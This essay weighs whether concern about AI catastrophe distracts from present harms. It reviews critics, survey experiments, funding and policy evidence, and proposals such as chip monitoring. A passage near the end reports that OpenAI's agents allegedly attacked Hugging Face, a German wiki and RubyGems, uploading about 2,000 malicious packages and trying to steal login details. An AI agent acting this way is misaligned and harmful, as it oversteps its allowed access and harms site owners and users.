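Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* that concern about catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. In a passage that Carlini quotes, they write that people who work on current harms start from civil and human rights, while people who work on AI safety start from "a place of concern about fake scenarios". Similar complaints were common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *The AI debate is happening in a cocoon*, Myers West and Kak objected that much of the discussion was far removed from how people use AI.

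The science writer Philip Ball makes both complaints. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) cites the policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who says that claims about extinction may create a "convenient smokescreen" for real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball lists fraud, deepfakes and copyright violations among those dangers, and adds that alarmism might become a kind of salesmanship. In October, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he went further and described extinction as a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else.

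Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public at enormous valuations.

Neither complaint bears on whether the danger is real. Companies that sell smoke alarms gain from people's fear of fire, but the risk of fire is still real. Serazio himself says that a warning can be both true and a sales pitch, and Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But a speaker's interests do matter when the only reason to believe a claim is that the speaker made it. Ball is right to complain that hardly anyone asked Hubinger how he arrived at his 10 per cent figure.

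The claim about advertising is plausible but hard to test. The fear is older than the products. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) recalls spending months with people who held it more than a decade ago, when AI was still "basically an abstract notion". Judging from Serazio's research, the companies' commercials don't mention extinction much either. He studied more than seventy and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, in scenes where AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. Investors may respond differently from television viewers, but nobody seems to have measured whether warning about extinction raises a company's value.

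*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes the distraction argument as a causal chain in which talk of extinction leads to hype and investment, and these lead to neglect of present harms. The paper questions each link. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush then made people afraid. It also notes that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. But it concedes that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well draw attention away from present harms.

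### Five headlines and a questionnaire

If talk of extinction distracts people, reading about it should make them worry less about immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

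Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in how they were written. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

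The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
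| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

*P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. The adjusted values allow for this.

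Only one of the seven changes is a fall. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result just short of significance after adjustment. This fall did not recur in Study 3, where the figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Unlike Study 2, though, Study 3 had no British participants and asked people to rate more statements. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

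This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss bias, misinformation or job losses. It provides little evidence about the kind of distraction that concerns Bender and Hanna, because a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose between dangers that a survey respondent can both rate nine out of ten. Participants also answered just after reading five headlines, which is very different from living through months of coverage.

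In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the finding more carefully than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. Some readers have been less careful, and one LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

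No one seems to have published an independent replication of the experiments. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the question contested. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can overlook documented harms, and concludes that the experiments do not settle the question for funding and regulation.

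In the nearest thing to a follow-up, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. They argue that appeals based on extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, talk of extinction draws less public concern away from present harm than critics fear, though it might still draw away much of the attention of ministers and donors.

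### Budgets and laws

There is little evidence on whether concern about catastrophe has drawn institutions' attention away from present harm, and it is mixed. Much of it dates from 2023, when a statement on extinction risk, signed by AI scientists in May, made the subject respectable. Five months later President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt at length with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI Safety Summit in November is better evidence of such a shift, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected with catastrophe. The organisers said that other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

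Funding for work on present harms continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. But the second grant might have been larger without the talk of extinction, and one foundation's grants cannot show what governments would have spent.

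According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe. The article's greater concern is poorer countries, where it argues that a focus on extinction helps to attract investment while the people already suffering go unnoticed.

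Carlini gives one clear example of resources being diverted for a reason other than fear of catastrophe. He quotes the journalist Karen Hao's account of the Chinese company Baidu, where staff using AI to look for new drugs had to suspend their work and give up their computer chips so that the company could build a rival to ChatGPT.

### Soot and carbon dioxide

Carlini compares the two camps to protesters outside a coal power station. Some live nearby and complain about the soot their families breathe. Others, mostly from further away, complain about climate change. A third group carries signs saying pollution is good for you. Carlini thinks the first two groups have far more in common with each other than with the third, and that people worried about AI should likewise work together against those who want to push ahead regardless.

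He also denies that the two camps compete for the same researchers. He wants to recruit from the much larger group of people who now make models more capable. After looking through the papers at a 2025 conference on language models, he estimated that about 80 per cent were about improving models and perhaps 10 per cent were about safety, on a strict count. If one in eight of the people improving models switched to safety, the amount of safety research would double without taking anyone away from work on present harms. People's skills also differ, so an expert on labour law who stopped studying job losses would not become an expert on bioweapons.

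In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned against letting "the bugbear of existential risk" detract from more immediate harms. Carlini reports that Kapoor has since said publicly that he regrets the sentence and wishes they had not used the word "detract". This is Carlini's account of a conversation, and it doesn't mean Kapoor now expects a catastrophe.

The coal comparison assumes that the catastrophic danger is real, which Bender and Hanna deny. Scientists have measured the warming that coal causes, but nobody has observed an AI system threatening human survival. To someone who thinks the scenarios are fake, the second group of protesters is complaining about something that doesn't exist. The comparison also shows how allies can come to disagree. Closing the power station would satisfy both groups, but a filter on the chimney would remove most of the soot and leave the carbon dioxide.

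*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. For example, if AI-written falsehoods destroy people's trust in health authorities, the next pandemic could kill more people. In that case, work on misinformation would address both concerns. The paper proposes such mechanisms but does not estimate how large their effects are.

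### Warnings that work as praise

Talk of catastrophe might also do harm by making AI sound more reliable than it is. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who said human-level AI was close wanted to slow its development but sped it up instead. He says they gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to national survival. He describes how Dario Amodei refused to let the American military use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance or for drones with no human in the loop, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then signed a contract with OpenAI. Marcus fears that governments will use unreliable systems in war and escalate a conflict by accident.

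Marcus says only that hype was "perhaps in part" behind Hegseth's conduct, and that caution is justified. Officials also hear about AI's powers from the companies' salespeople, who have more reason to exaggerate them. A warning about extinction contains two claims, that AI is powerful and that people can't control it. An official who believed both would keep AI away from weapons, but one who remembered only that it is powerful might not.

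The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give this worry a little support, since people who read about extinction came to see AI as more capable of causing it. The experiments did not test whether those people would also trust a chatbot more with a medical question. In some of the trials described earlier, people relied on these systems too much, but those trials did not examine why people trusted them.

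### If progress stops

Carlini thinks the right division of effort between present and long-term harms depends on how much language models will improve. If he knew they would stop improving within a year or so, he would advise against working on the more speculative dangers, because he does not think today's models threaten human survival. If he knew they would be able to do anything a person can do within two years, he would put much more weight on the long-term risks. Because he was unsure which to expect, he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction.

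A calculation with invented numbers shows why the forecast matters so much. Suppose that a year of research on present harms does 1 unit of good whatever happens, and that a year of research on catastrophe does 5 units if progress continues and none if it stops. Two people can reason correctly from different forecasts and disagree about which research is the distraction. Someone who gives continued progress a 10 per cent chance will value a year of research on catastrophe at 0.5 units, less than a year on present harms, while someone who gives it a 60 per cent chance will value the same year at 3 units. In practice the first few researchers on any problem tend to do the most good, so even people with firm forecasts have some reason to support both.

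The two futures are also more alike than Carlini suggests. If models stopped improving tomorrow, companies could still put error-prone agents in charge of power grids. And continued progress would make some present harms worse, including surveillance and blackmail.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent problems, while research on misalignment continues. It said that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents could soon do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It also cited a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would produce general intelligence.

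The researchers may still be right about general intelligence, but the claim that progress had slowed now looks wrong. METR's time horizon for the best models has grown many times over since early 2025. Putting present harms first therefore needs a different justification, such as that they are certain and catastrophe is not. AI companies can benefit from playing down catastrophe as well as from playing it up. Brookings discloses that it receives unrestricted donations from Meta, which develops such models, and says that donations do not influence its findings.

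By September 2026 some people on the left, where scepticism had been strongest, were also changing their minds. In February, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* had quoted *The Nation*, an American magazine, as saying that AI "knows" things only as a calculator does. Seven months later *The Nation* published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which compares the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are many more. The Hugging Face break-in was followed by reports that OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a code library used by programmers around the world. Researchers said that the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal login details, but OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign".

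Futrelle concludes that people should be afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively. The incidents justify aggressive regulation even if AI poses no risk of extinction, because they have already harmed real victims. Ball considers the Hugging Face story a weak argument that AI could cause human extinction and blames OpenAI's poor security, but he also wants urgent legislation.

### Where the concerns meet and where they conflict

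A legal duty to report serious incidents, keep the records and let outside investigators read them would serve both concerns. Futrelle writes that outside researchers attribute attacks on more than two dozen sites to OpenAI's agents, and that the company has not officially confirmed several of them. The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning never saw what ChatGPT had told him. Such a law would need strict limits on who may read a patient's conversations.

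The two concerns conflict over the monitoring of computer chips. Carlini mentions a proposal to make every chip in the world report its computations to a government authority, so that nobody could secretly train a dangerous model. He considers this reasonable for someone who believes everyone will otherwise die, but heavy-handed authoritarianism for anyone else. A government could also use this access to watch its critics, which is one of the present harms people want to prevent. Limiting the rule to the largest data centres would protect most people's privacy, but the rule would fail if developers learned to train dangerous models in smaller ones.
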